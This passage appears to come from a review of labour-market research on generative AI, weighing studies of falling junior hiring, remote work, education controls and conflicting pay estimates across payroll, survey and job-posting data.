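Workers over 30 show no clear gap. This is evidence against a slump in demand for everything an exposed occupation produces, because a slump should hurt its older workers too. It doesn't rule out a general hiring freeze, which would hurt young people most whatever its cause.

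The study's most direct evidence on how AI might be involved comes from separating automating use from augmenting use. Young workers' employment grew about 10 points less in occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher, while augmenting use made no clear difference. Later releases of the Claude data give a similar figure for automating use, −8.4 points. These labels describe only the chats, not their effect on jobs. The augmenting scale is also a rougher measure, because occupations at the bottom of it have hardly any recorded use of Claude.

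Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge and complements experience. Entry-level employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend more on codified knowledge, and employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that depend more on tacit knowledge. The result for codified knowledge is no longer significant after they control for the share of workers with a degree, but the result for tacit knowledge remains significant.

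### Fewer hires, not more departures

After 2022, a gap in the hiring of young workers opened between highly exposed and unexposed jobs. Departures of young workers fell over the same period, at least as much in highly exposed jobs as in unexposed ones, so rising departures don't explain a decline in the number of young workers in exposed jobs.

Suppose a firm employs 100 juniors, and 40% of them leave the group each year because they resign, are promoted or turn 26. The firm normally hires 40 replacements a year. If it cuts hiring to 35, it has 95 juniors after one year and eventually settles at 87.5, when the number leaving each year also falls to 35. The group shrinks by an eighth without any dismissals.

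Young people in exposed jobs might be unusually vulnerable to a general slowdown in hiring. Many of these jobs require a degree, so people enter them at 22 or later, and employment among 22- to 25-year-olds depends heavily on new hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could matter, but they found a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, whose dependence on new hiring differs less between exposed and unexposed work.

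### Interest rates and the technology slump

The next table shows how controlling for other characteristics of occupations affects the gap between the most and least exposed fifths for 22–25-year-olds.

| Characteristic held constant | Firms observed since 2018 (points) | Firms observed since 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
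| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 (significant only at the 10% level) | −5.9 (not significant) |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | −8.0 (not significant) | −5.1 (not significant) |

Interest rates were already rising when ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) with raising this as a rival explanation. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the estimate, but this check may miss the effect of the 2022 increases on office jobs, because the sensitivity scores are based on rate changes before 2020, which mostly affected industries that produce goods. The timing is better evidence against the interest rate explanation, because the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and then fallen.

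The slump in technology hiring doesn't explain the gap either. The estimate is −19.0 points without computer occupations and −16.6 without technology firms, compared with −19.3 for all occupations. The fall was steepest in the West and in the states that use Claude most. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth dropped by about 21% in the West, against 7% in the South. We would expect both patterns if AI were responsible, but the West also has many technology firms, and the regional comparison does not exclude them.

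Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared exposed and unexposed jobs within the same firm to account for shocks to particular employers. By June 2026, employment of young workers had fallen by about 7% in the most exposed fifth and about 10% in the next fifth, both relative to the least exposed. When they kept only firms with larger numbers of workers in each group, the estimated decline for the most exposed fifth shrank to 5% or 6% and was no longer statistically significant.

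The 16% in the earlier version came from this kind of within-firm comparison, so that estimate has shrunk by more than half, even with nine more months of data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the change to better matching of occupation codes and filling in missing ones, and acknowledge that these choices affect the within-firm results more than the raw comparison. Much of the 19% may therefore reflect differences between firms with more and fewer exposed staff.

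### The pandemic boom

Young workers' employment in exposed jobs grew unusually fast early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home and restaurants closed. Relative to the least exposed fifth, it rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level by mid-2020. It was back near that level by November 2022, and its total fall since mid-2020 is about 30 points.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the fall were only a return to normal, it should have stopped at the old level. It continued for more than three years and took the gap about 17 points below that level.

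The pace of the decline gives less support to an AI explanation. The decline was 13 points between mid-2020 and November 2022 and 17 points between November 2022 and June 2026, or about 5 points a year in both periods. On these rounded figures, it did not speed up after ChatGPT's release. AI may have taken over as the cause just as the pandemic effect ran out, or a single slower change, such as remote work or a weakening market for graduates, may have caused the decline throughout. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because unemployment claims from exposed workers rose similarly, and that rise also began before ChatGPT.

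### Remote work

In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work explains the fall in junior hiring better than AI does. Beginners who work from home are harder to supervise and learn more slowly, so hiring them becomes a worse investment. In one study they cite, sitting near colleagues increased the feedback that software engineers received by 18%.

Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. They measured remote work by the share of an occupation's advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered it. Across 683 occupations, the rankings by remote work and by beta have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and janitors and electricians are near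 the bottom.

Because the rankings are so similar, a study that includes only one may attribute the other's effects to it. Lambert and Schindler therefore estimated the effect of each on the junior share of new hires, first separately and then together. The table shows the change in this share after 2022 associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each.

| Comparison | Measure | Estimated separately (points) | Estimated together (points) |
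|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations within states or regions | Remote work | −1.69 | −1.42 |
| | AI exposure | −1.34 | −0.41 |
| Firms | Remote work | −1.88 | −1.57 |
| | AI exposure | −1.59 | −0.45 |

When remote work and AI exposure are both included, remote work keeps most of its effect, while the effect of AI exposure shrinks by about 70%. For job advertisements that ask for no more than three years' experience, the estimate for AI exposure turns positive. Lambert and Schindler's figures imply that by 2025 about one in 20 hires of financial analysts had shifted from a junior to a senior worker, relative to hires of carpenters.

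The result holds when any one of 18 occupation groups is dropped, and in 15 of 16 combinations of country and design. The study also found that firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later cut their junior share of hires by about one percentage point more than similar firms that had not.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they controlled for Lambert and Schindler's measure, their estimate fell only from 17.9 points to 15.2. Among occupations that people can't do from home, young workers also did worse in the more exposed ones. When the researchers followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as possible in the payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young hires.

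Lambert and Schindler classify workers as junior by job title and work history, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues use age, so a 24-year-old "senior associate" is junior only in the second study. Lambert and Schindler's LinkedIn data cover a broad range of employers, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues' payroll data do not. But payroll records are more reliable on who has a job, because LinkedIn profiles depend on people posting and updating them.

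Lambert and Schindler's comparison measures remote work by what employers offered but AI exposure by a 2023 judgment of what AI could do, with no measure of actual AI adoption. If the exposure scores are less accurate than the remote-work measure, the comparison may attribute some of AI's effect to remote work. They simulated this problem and found it unlikely to overturn their result, but the simulation assumed random errors, and the errors in exposure scores are probably not random.

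Remote work and AI may not be separate explanations. The economist David Deming argues in the Forked Lightning post *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that remote work split junior jobs into pieces of digital work that AI could then take on. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that firms that adopted remote work were later more likely to adopt generative AI. If remote work did lead to AI use, a regression that holds remote work constant also removes part of AI's effect.

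According to Deming, junior hiring began to decline in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Lambert and Schindler, describing the same data, put the break in late 2022, although they find that in some comparisons advertisements for less experienced workers began falling around 2020.

### Education

Education is the only control that greatly reduces the payroll estimate. Among firms observed since 2018, holding constant the share of workers with a degree halves the estimate, from −17.9 points to −9.1. Among firms observed since 2021, the estimate shrinks by more than two-thirds, to −5.9 points, and is no longer statistically significant.

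Graduates may be struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Because exposed occupations employ more graduates, their problems would then show up as an effect of exposure. But if AI is good at the codified knowledge that universities teach, degrees may be part of how AI affects people, and holding education constant would remove some of the real effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

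It is hard to tell from the data whether young workers' employment fell because of AI or because of a general problem with graduate jobs. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there are no unexposed graduate jobs to compare with exposed ones. In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall, with only small differences by exposure, which fits the second explanation.

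In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment grew in the least exposed jobs and fell in the most exposed ones, and this gap extended to workers up to age 30. A weak job market for graduates can't easily explain this pattern, so it is the better evidence for an effect of AI.

### A much smaller gap in the national survey

The payroll figures may not describe the whole country, because the American Community Survey, a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau, shows a much smaller gap. In that survey, employment of 22–25-year-olds grew 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, with a margin of error from 5.5 points less to 1.1 points more. The gap in the payroll data for the same years was 13.2 points.

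Restricting the survey to full-time employees, as in the payroll data, barely changes the results. The two sources agree in professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 21.3 points in the survey and 23.1 in the payroll data. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers' employment growing 24.5 points more in the most exposed fifth and the payroll data show it growing 7.4 points less.

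Part of the difference may come from the survey, because the Census Bureau changed how it weights responses in 2024. An unweighted count of respondents gives a gap of 4.7 points, still only about a third of the payroll figure. Young workers may also have moved from ADP's clients to employers outside the sample, such as new businesses. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the country as a whole. The evidence of a large gap in office-based industries is much stronger, because two independent sources show it.

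### Government wage records

Employers also report wages every quarter to state workforce agencies, which pass the records to the Census Bureau, according to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026). The Bureau uses the records to link workers to employers. They cover employers whether or not those employers buy payroll services from ADP.

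*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) uses tabulations of such records to compare combinations of industry and state. Employment of 22–24-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while employment in less exposed industries was stable. A drop in hiring caused most of the decline. The pattern appears in most sectors, although a few sectors dominate the most exposed group.

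By early 2025 the hiring rate had largely recovered, but Tucker attributes this to the smaller number of young workers still employed. For example, when the invented firm cuts hiring from 40 to 35 juniors, its hiring rate drops from 40% to 35%. The rate then climbs back to 40% as the group shrinks to 87.5, even though the firm still hires only 35.

Tucker estimates that interest-rate shocks could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025. Some comparisons also show trends changing around the start of the pandemic, and Tucker names remote work and rising education levels as possible reasons. But when ChatGPT came out, hiring to replace departing young workers dropped abruptly relative to replacement hiring for older workers in the same industries.

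It is unclear why hiring fell so abruptly. Few US businesses were using AI even in early 2024, so hardly any could have replaced junior workers with it a year earlier. Either firms cut hiring in anticipation of AI, or something else changed at about the same time.

### Firms that recruited people to install AI

A more direct approach is to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", someone who would build generative AI into the firm's work. Using LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements, they found 10,433 adopters among about 281,000 firms. The adopters had 16% of the jobs in the data.

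Junior employment followed parallel trends at firms that adopted AI and at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at the adopters from the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to the other firms. Senior employment did not show a similar break. Hosseini and Lichtinger got about the same estimate when they compared juniors with seniors in the same firm and quarter, which removes the effect of any shock that hits all of a firm's staff equally.

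Junior jobs in highly exposed occupations shrank by about 7% relative to those in less exposed ones. Slower hiring again explains the decline, as juniors at firms that adopted AI were less likely to leave than juniors elsewhere. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in the adopting firms' advertisements for junior roles, but not in those for senior roles. Interest rates could more easily explain a fall in the number of junior jobs than a change in their content.

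Hosseini and Lichtinger recognise that the decline came surprisingly early. They suggest that firms stopped filling posts they expected AI to take over soon, because not hiring people is cheaper than dismissing them later. They can't test this explanation with their data. If firms overestimated what AI would do, hiring could partly recover.

The firms that adopted AI are larger than other firms and chose to adopt it, so they may also differ in ways that affect junior hiring. If they were quicker to allow remote work, this comparison has the same problem as the one based on exposure scores. It also doesn't measure how many junior jobs the economy lost in total, because firms that didn't adopt AI may have hired some of the people the adopters turned away.

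### Job advertisements

Job advertisements show whether employers are looking for fewer people. *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, a September 2026 analysis by Dodini and Smith for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, uses online postings in Texas. It scores each occupation by the share of its tasks that people automate with Claude, and compares occupations within the same industry so that a slump in one industry would not distort the result.

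Postings had fallen 5% by the end of 2023 and about 8% by early 2025 for each additional 10 points in the share of tasks that can be automated. The same calculation for the whole United States gave similar results. Firms that were already advertising before ChatGPT reduced their postings by about as much, so the decline doesn't come mainly from new businesses that need fewer staff.

Ten points is a large difference on this scale. Nearly 5% of medical records technicians' tasks are automatable, and Dodini and Smith's figures imply an average of about 4% for advertised jobs. Because this average is low, their estimate of automation's effect on all online postings in Texas is also small, a reduction of 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

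The study does not measure workers' ages. Because fewer than half of typical job postings ask for more than two years' experience, Dodini and Smith infer that beginners bear much of the loss. The postings also cover construction, farming and personal services poorly.

### Why fewer hires need not raise measured unemployment

These declines in hiring look hard to reconcile with household surveys that show little or no extra unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations. *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure* (Atkinson and Yamco, January 2026), also for the Dallas Fed, used the CPS to track people's moves between work, unemployment and being outside the labour force. Among 20–24-year-olds, the employment share of the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4% in November 2022 to 15.5% in September 2025.

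Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to move from a job into unemployment. Unemployed people's chances of finding work fell in every group. But among people entering the labour force, the share who found a job in the most exposed occupations in their first month, without first being unemployed, has dropped by more than three percentage points since November 2023, while the share finding one in the least exposed occupations held steady.

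Many people who fail to get a job in an exposed occupation do not raise its unemployment rate, because they take other work, leave the labour force or have no previous occupation on record. Others are counted under their previous occupation, which may be less exposed. If a computing graduate who last worked as a waiter cannot find a programming job, the CPS records an unemployed waiter, which raises unemployment in one of the least exposed occupations. Atkinson and Yamco avoid using unemployed people's occupations for this reason.

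The numbers are also small relative to the whole economy. Workers aged 20 to 24 make up about 9% of the labour force, so a fall of 0.9 percentage points in their employment is about 0.08% of the labour force, or roughly 140,000 people. Atkinson and Yamco calculate that even if all of them had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 points.

The unemployment rate among new graduates is a more sensitive measure, and it rose by 1.6 percentage points in the three years to early 2026, according to SIEPR. But it covers all new graduates, so it can't show how much of the increase comes from exposed occupations.

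## What has happened to pay

Workers in exposed occupations already earned more than others before ChatGPT, by 47% in Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison. *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert Drowns, 2025) found that exposure itself is associated with slightly higher pay. Researchers disagree about whether the pay gap has widened or narrowed since late 2022. Their estimates for exposed workers range from a relative gain of $89 a week to a relative fall of more than 10%.

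### Why average pay can mislead

Average pay rises when employers hire fewer juniors, even if nobody gets a raise, but this composition effect is probably modest. If juniors make up 10% of an occupation and earn 60% as much as their colleagues, a 19% fall in their number, the headline gap in the ADP payroll study, raises average pay by about 0.7%. Some reported pay differences are not much bigger.

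Pay also adjusts slowly, because employers seldom cut the wages of people they already employ. They can offer new recruits less, or give raises smaller than inflation. Suppose a firm cuts starting pay by 10% and replaces 15% of its staff each year. After *n* years, average pay has fallen by:

10% × (1 − 0.85^n)

Average pay would fall by 1.5% after one year and 3.9% after three, even though pay in job offers would fall by 10%. Both problems tend to hide a fall in exposed workers' pay, so flat average pay is weak evidence that AI has done no harm.

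### Averages by industry and occupation

Davis, an economist at the Dallas Fed, compared industries using the Felten index of AI exposure. From autumn 2022, average weekly pay rose 8.5% in the most exposed tenth of industries and 7.5% nationally, before adjusting for inflation. In computer systems design it rose 16.7%, although the industry lost 5% of its jobs. We would expect both changes if firms had mainly stopped recruiting lower-paid juniors, so the pay figure doesn't show that the remaining programmers got large raises. Across 205 occupations, Davis found no relationship between exposure and pay growth since 2022.

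In *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025) found a clear gain in pay for workers in exposed occupations. They used CPS earnings from January 2010 to August 2025 and scored each occupation by the share of its tasks that appear in Claude conversations. They counted an occupation as exposed if it scored above the median, which was only 12.5%.

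In an ordinary difference-in-differences comparison, exposed workers gained an extra $96 a week. The researchers then used synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights unexposed occupations so that their combined earnings follow each exposed occupation's path before ChatGPT. It also gives more weight to the earlier months that best predict the later ones. With this method, the average gain was $89 a week in 2010 prices, or roughly $130 in 2025 prices.

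The unemployment estimates depended more on the method. Ordinary difference-in-differences showed a relative rise of 1.2 percentage points, but the two groups were already diverging before ChatGPT. The synthetic comparison showed a rise of 0.2 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that language models raised workers' productivity and that the benefit appeared in pay.

A change in how the CPS records high earnings could account for much of the gain. The CPS caps the earnings it publishes to protect privacy. Until April 2024 it recorded everyone above $2,884 a week as earning $2,884. It then began recording top earners at the average for the highest-paid 3%. If one worker in 20 in an occupation earned $5,000 a week throughout, the occupation's average would rise by about $106 under the new rule, or roughly $70 in 2010 prices, without any raises. High earners are more common in exposed occupations,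 and the earnings of those occupations rose sharply in 2024 and 2025. Chen and colleagues mention the new rule but report no test of whether it affects their result.

Comparing raises in dollars also makes high earners' gains look larger. Between December 2022 and August 2025, weekly earnings rose by about $105 in the more exposed half of occupations and $60 in the less exposed half. A 10% raise would add $105 to a weekly wage of $1,050 and $60 to one of $600.

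### Apollo's estimate of a 6.7% fall

Edlich and Slok (2026), two economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, reported the opposite in July 2026. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* uses inflation-adjusted average wages for 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, taken from the government's yearly employer survey. They counted an occupation as highly exposed if its observed exposure, the score based on Claude use, was at least 0.5. After 2022, pay in those occupations fell by 6.7% relative to the others, and employment did not change significantly. They infer that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down pay, and that this costs workers $28 billion a year.

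The 6.7% estimate concerns the level of pay, although the paper describes it as a slowdown in wage growth. The outcome in the regression is the logarithm of the wage, and the estimate compares average pay in 2023–2025 with average pay in 2015–2022.

Only 11 of the 321 occupations pass the cut-off. They employ 5.8 million people, nearly half of them customer service representatives. The others include computer programmers, data entry keyers, wholesale sales representatives and market research analysts. The result changes a great deal when the cut-off moves:

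| Minimum score for high exposure | Relative change in real pay |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | −1.9% |
| 0.5 | −6.7% |
| 0.6 | −1.7% (not significant) |

Edlich and Slok argue that a stricter definition picks out a more heavily affected group. If so, the largest fall should be at a cut-off of 0.6. Raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.6 removes only database architects, financial analysts, software testers and statistical assistants, who together make up about 0.4% of workers.

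The paper's appendix lists the change in real pay for each occupation between 2022 and 2024. On a simple average, pay fell by 0.9% in the 11 exposed occupations and rose by 0.4% in the rest, a gap of 1.3 percentage points. For the gap to average 6.7% over 2023–2025, pay in the exposed occupations would have had to drop by well over 10% in 2025 alone. More likely, their pay was already falling relative to other occupations before 2022, or the main regression has a problem. Weighted by the number of workers, real pay in the 11 occupations rose by about 0.8%, because customer service representatives gained 2.6%.

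The evidence that low earners suffered most is also weak. Edlich and Slok report that pay fell by 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of occupations and 24.3% for service workers, with no significant change for the highest-paid quarter. But at most one of the 11 occupations, medical transcriptionists, is a service occupation, and its real pay fell by 1.5% between 2022 and 2024. The paper also gives an estimate for blue-collar workers, although none of the 11 occupations is blue-collar. The regressions for separate groups therefore probably used the exposure score itself instead of the cut-off. If so, the 24.3% is the estimated fall for a move from a score of 0 to 1, but the highest score in the data is 0.75. Edlich and Slok advise caution about the service figure, which comes from a small sample.

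The choice of occupations adds to the doubt, because cooks, janitors, waiters and heavy truck drivers, which are among the largest low-paid occupations in the country, are all missing from the data. Edlich and Slok think that the missing occupations are mostly small. A relative fall of 1% to 2% in exposed pay, as at the other two cut-offs, is a more believable reading of these data than 6.7%.

### People who stayed and people who moved

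Payroll records avoid some of these problems because they show each worker's pay. In the ADP data, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that growth in inflation-adjusted base pay differed little by age or AI exposure. They then looked separately at two groups of workers to account for changes in who was employed.

Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew more slowly in more exposed jobs, at all ages. Among new hires, young workers' starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure, and older workers' starting pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues consider all these differences small compared with the gap of about 20 points in young workers' employment. They suggest that AI is raising pay in some jobs and lowering it in others, or that pay has not had time to adjust.

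Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions, overtime, tips and company shares. These are largest in well-paid, highly exposed jobs, and a firm can cut a bonus much more easily than a salary. If a software company halved its share awards, these data would not show it.

Ahn and Carollo also followed individuals, using about 300,000 CPS records of 12-month changes in hourly pay. Their regression controls for age, sex, education, industry, month and the number of vacancies per job seeker in the person's occupation. Before 2023, pay grew 0.79 percentage points faster for workers whose occupations were one standard deviation more exposed to AI. From 2023, it grew 0.37 points faster. For workers in industries with one standard deviation more AI adoption, the difference shrank from 1.82 points to 0.25.

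Exposed workers' pay was therefore still growing slightly faster than other workers', so the pay gap was still widening, but much more slowly than before. Ahn and Carollo think demand for exposed workers has weakened.

The shortage of workers after the pandemic could also have reduced exposed workers' advantage, even if AI had no effect. It strengthened the bargaining position of low-paid workers, who are mostly in less exposed jobs, and their raises may have sped up as a result. The controls for vacancies should remove some of this effect, but perhaps not all of it.

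The results are more complicated when estimated separately for people who changed employer and people who stayed. The next table sums the coefficients from that regression. Each figure is the difference in 12-month pay growth, in percentage points, associated with one standard deviation more exposure or adoption.

| | Before 2023 | From 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure, stayed with employer | +0.7 | +0.2 |
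| Exposure, changed employer | +1.9 | +4.7 |
| Adoption, stayed with employer | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| Adoption, changed employer | +15.3 | −2.6 |

Since 2023, exposed workers who changed jobs have done better than before, while job changers in industries that use a lot of AI have done worse. Ahn and Carollo see signs of a growing pay gap between these groups. But the estimates for job changers are very imprecise. A 15-point gain per standard deviation of adoption is hard to believe, and the increase for exposed job changers is significant only at the 10% level. The figures for people who stayed in their jobs are more reliable. Like the payroll data, they show that exposed workers' raises have weakened relative to other people's.

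### Pay on offer to new hires

Starting pay should respond sooner than average pay, and *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) found that starting pay fell the most. The study covered only knowledge-intensive industries, such as information, finance, professional services and administrative services. It measured occupations' exposure using the ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* and compared occupations at the 90th percentile of exposure with those at the 10th.

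The first analysis uses median hourly pay from the government's employer survey, comparing occupations within the same industry and year and controlling for remote work. Relative pay in the occupations more exposed to AI was 6.7% lower by 2024 and 4.9% lower by 2025, with no detectable change in employment. There was no systematic divergence before 2022.

The size of this estimate depends heavily on weights that make exposed and unexposed occupations more comparable in remote work, industry and broad type of job. The average fall since 2022 is 4.6% with these weights, about 1.3% without them, and about 6.8% with weights from a different statistical model. Because all three estimates show a fall, the direction is more certain than the size.

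Azar and colleagues then used Revelio's data on jobs and workers, which run to June 2026. They compared occupations within the same firm and year and allowed for changes in each metropolitan area. By 2026, starting pay in occupations at the 90th percentile of AI exposure had fallen 10.8% relative to those at the 10th percentile, and advertised pay had fallen 8.7%. The fall in starting pay was largest in information and finance, and at firms with more than 250 employees.

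The mix of new workers does not seem to explain the estimate. Controlling for their sex, race and college education left it almost unchanged, and also controlling for experience reduced it by only about 6%.

Revelio uses a model to estimate most starting pay, so some of the fall could come from how the model values particular job titles. Advertised wages, which employers state directly, fell too, but they cover fewer jobs and are not always what new employees get.

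The strictest comparisons control for any shock to an occupation within a firm and within a metropolitan area, and still show a fall. But they rely on small differences in the mix of detailed jobs within an occupation, which come from the same job titles used to estimate pay.

### Fewer moves between employers

Changing jobs, or being able to, is one of the main ways people get a raise. Azar and colleagues found that exposed workers now change jobs less often. Going from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure is associated with a fall of 2.8 percentage points in the yearly rate of moves to another job, more than a quarter of the earlier rate. The rate at which people left jobs for a long spell without work did not change significantly.

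They also found that a 1% higher advertised wage lowers departures by about 2.3% on average. This effect weakened after ChatGPT's release, most of all in occupations highly exposed to AI. If workers rarely leave over pay, an employer can pay them less than their work is worth.

Azar and colleagues convert the response, *η*, into an implied gap between what a worker adds to the firm's revenue and what the firm pays, as a share of pay:

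gap = 1 / (2 × |η|)

In the most exposed fifth, *η* went from −5.16 to −2.95, so the gap grew from 9.7% of pay to 17.0%. In the least exposed fifth, *η* went from −1.87 to about −1.36, and the gap grew from 26.7% to about 36.9%. The proportional increase is much larger for the exposed group, as Azar and colleagues stress. But if workers' contributions had stayed the same, the wider gaps would imply pay cuts of about 6% for the most exposed workers and 7% for the least exposed, so the calculation does not explain why exposed workers fell behind. Azar and colleagues present it as an illustration that relies on strong assumptions, including no bargaining over pay.

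Workers changing jobs less often could hold down pay even if AI does none of their work. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) points out that a year of executives talking about replacing staff could scare workers out of asking for more money or changing jobs. The share of US workers quitting their jobs has returned to about its mid-2010s level. Fear of AI would still be an effect of AI, but it could fade quickly if the predicted layoffs did not happen.

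### Where the estimates conflict

| Study | Measure of pay | Comparison | Result for exposed workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis | Average weekly pay | Most exposed tenth of industries with the nation | 1 point more growth since 2022 |
| Chen and colleagues | Average weekly earnings | Occupations above median exposure with matched ones below | +$89 a week (2010 prices) |
| Edlich and Slok | Average wage in the occupation | 11 occupations with 310 | −6.7%, or about −2% with other cut-offs |
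| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Base pay | Fifths of occupations by exposure | Little difference |
| Ahn and Carollo | Each person's pay growth over 12 months | One standard deviation of exposure | Advantage halved, from 0.8 to 0.4 points |
| Azar and colleagues | Median hourly pay | 90th percentile of exposure with 10th | −4.9% by 2025 |
| Azar and colleagues | Starting pay | 90th percentile of exposure with 10th | −10.8% by 2026 |

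Slow adjustment can explain some of the differences between these results. If starting pay fell by 10.8% and firms replaced their staff gradually, average pay would fall by less, which is roughly what Azar and colleagues found. Changes in the mix of workers and the new cap on CPS earnings could explain why two studies of average pay show gains.

Neither explains why the findings on new hires' pay conflict. The payroll records cover what employers actually pay, and they show no fall in starting pay for young recruits in exposed jobs. The samples may account for part of the difference. Azar and colleagues looked only at knowledge-intensive industries and compared jobs within the same firm, whereas the payroll comparison covers all industries and does not adjust for the employer. If well-paying firms did a larger share of the hiring for exposed jobs after 2022, starting pay in those jobs could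 hold up overall while falling within each firm.

Firms may also be hiring more selectively. A firm that hires half as many juniors can pick the strongest candidates and pay them near the top of a lower range. Its advertised pay would then fall without a drop in actual starting pay. Azar and colleagues control for education and experience, but not for how good the candidates are.

Nobody has yet shown which explanation is right. Until someone does, the 10.8% is better read as a warning about job offers in some office industries than as a measure of how exposed workers' pay has changed overall.

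### The value of experience

An occupation's average pay can also hide opposite changes for beginners and experienced workers. AI may replace beginners' textbook knowledge while making experienced workers more valuable. Davis tested this using the experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. The median premium is 40%. It is under 10% for fast-food cooks, ticket agents and dry cleaners, and over 100% for lawyers, insurance underwriters, credit analysts and marketing specialists.

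Davis then let the link between exposure and wage growth vary with the premium. The effect of one standard deviation more exposure on annual pay growth was:

- −0.28 percentage points in an occupation with no premium
- −0.05 points at the median premium, which is indistinguishable from zero
- about +0.2 points at the 90th percentile of premiums

Because the regression assumes a straight line, these figures imply that the effect changes from negative to positive at a premium of about 49%. The effects are small. After 2022, average pay growth in these occupations was 2.2 points above its pre-pandemic trend, a difference about eight times the size of the largest effect.

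The pattern fits the theory, but Davis used pay growth for whole occupations and did not follow entrants and veterans separately. A change in the mix of workers could produce part of the same pattern. If the share of entrants in an occupation falls from 20% to 15% and nobody's pay changes, average pay rises by 2.8% if experienced workers earn twice as much as entrants, but by only 0.5% if they earn 10% more. Fewer entry-level hires would therefore raise average pay most where the experience premium is high. They would barely change average pay where the premium is low, so the pay loss in those occupations is the more convincing half of the result.

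Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, looked at individual workers instead, using CPS earnings from 2018 to June 2026. They compared the most exposed quarter of occupations on the Felten index with the least exposed quarter. For each group, they estimated how much more people earn for each extra year of schooling and of experience, before and after ChatGPT's release. They counted experience as the time since a person would have left school, because the CPS does not record years of work.

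Before the release, each additional year of schooling was associated with about 7.5% higher pay in exposed occupations. That return then fell by 0.55 percentage points relative to the change in unexposed occupations. For a four-year degree, this is a relative loss of about 2 log points from a premium of roughly 30, so graduates in exposed jobs still earn much more than non-graduates.

The return to experience rose by 0.26 points a year for people with three years of experience, did not change significantly at 15 years, and fell by 0.12 points at 25 years. Those figures lie on a straight line:

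change in the return ≈ 0.31 − 0.017 × years of experience

Over a career, the changes add up to a pay gain of about 2.8% for a worker with 18 years of experience, compared with a complete beginner with the same schooling, and about 1.6% for a worker with 30 years. The gain is smaller for late-career workers because their most recent years of experience add less to their pay than they used to. This may be because some of what they know concerns older ways of working.

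Levy Yeyati and colleagues also adjusted for the change to the CPS earnings cap by applying a single cap to every year. The return to schooling then fell by 0.53 points, almost the same as without the adjustment. Leaving out the technology sector made little difference, and they found no effect when they used a false start date at the beginning of the pandemic. Choosier hiring of beginners would have raised beginners' pay and flattened the early part of the curve, so it can't explain why the curve got steeper.

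The timing fits an AI explanation less well, because the return to schooling fell in the first year after ChatGPT's release, when few firms were using AI. A general decline in demand for graduates in office jobs could also have caused that fall, although it would not obviously raise the value of early experience.

In the Revelio data, a worker's position in the firm seems to matter as well as age. By 2026, the relative fall in starting pay was about 7.5% for junior positions and 3.2% for mid-level ones, and it was not significant for senior positions. Among juniors, Azar and colleagues found the largest fall for people over 40. Someone who changes career at 45 and takes a junior job in an exposed occupation may therefore face the same weak offers as a new graduate.

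Software developers are a partial exception. In the payroll data, pay grew faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the difference had shrunk by mid-2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may mainly have stopped hiring lower-paid engineers, which would raise average pay among the young developers who remained.

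## How the burden differs between knowledge workers and other groups

### White-collar jobs and the rest of the economy

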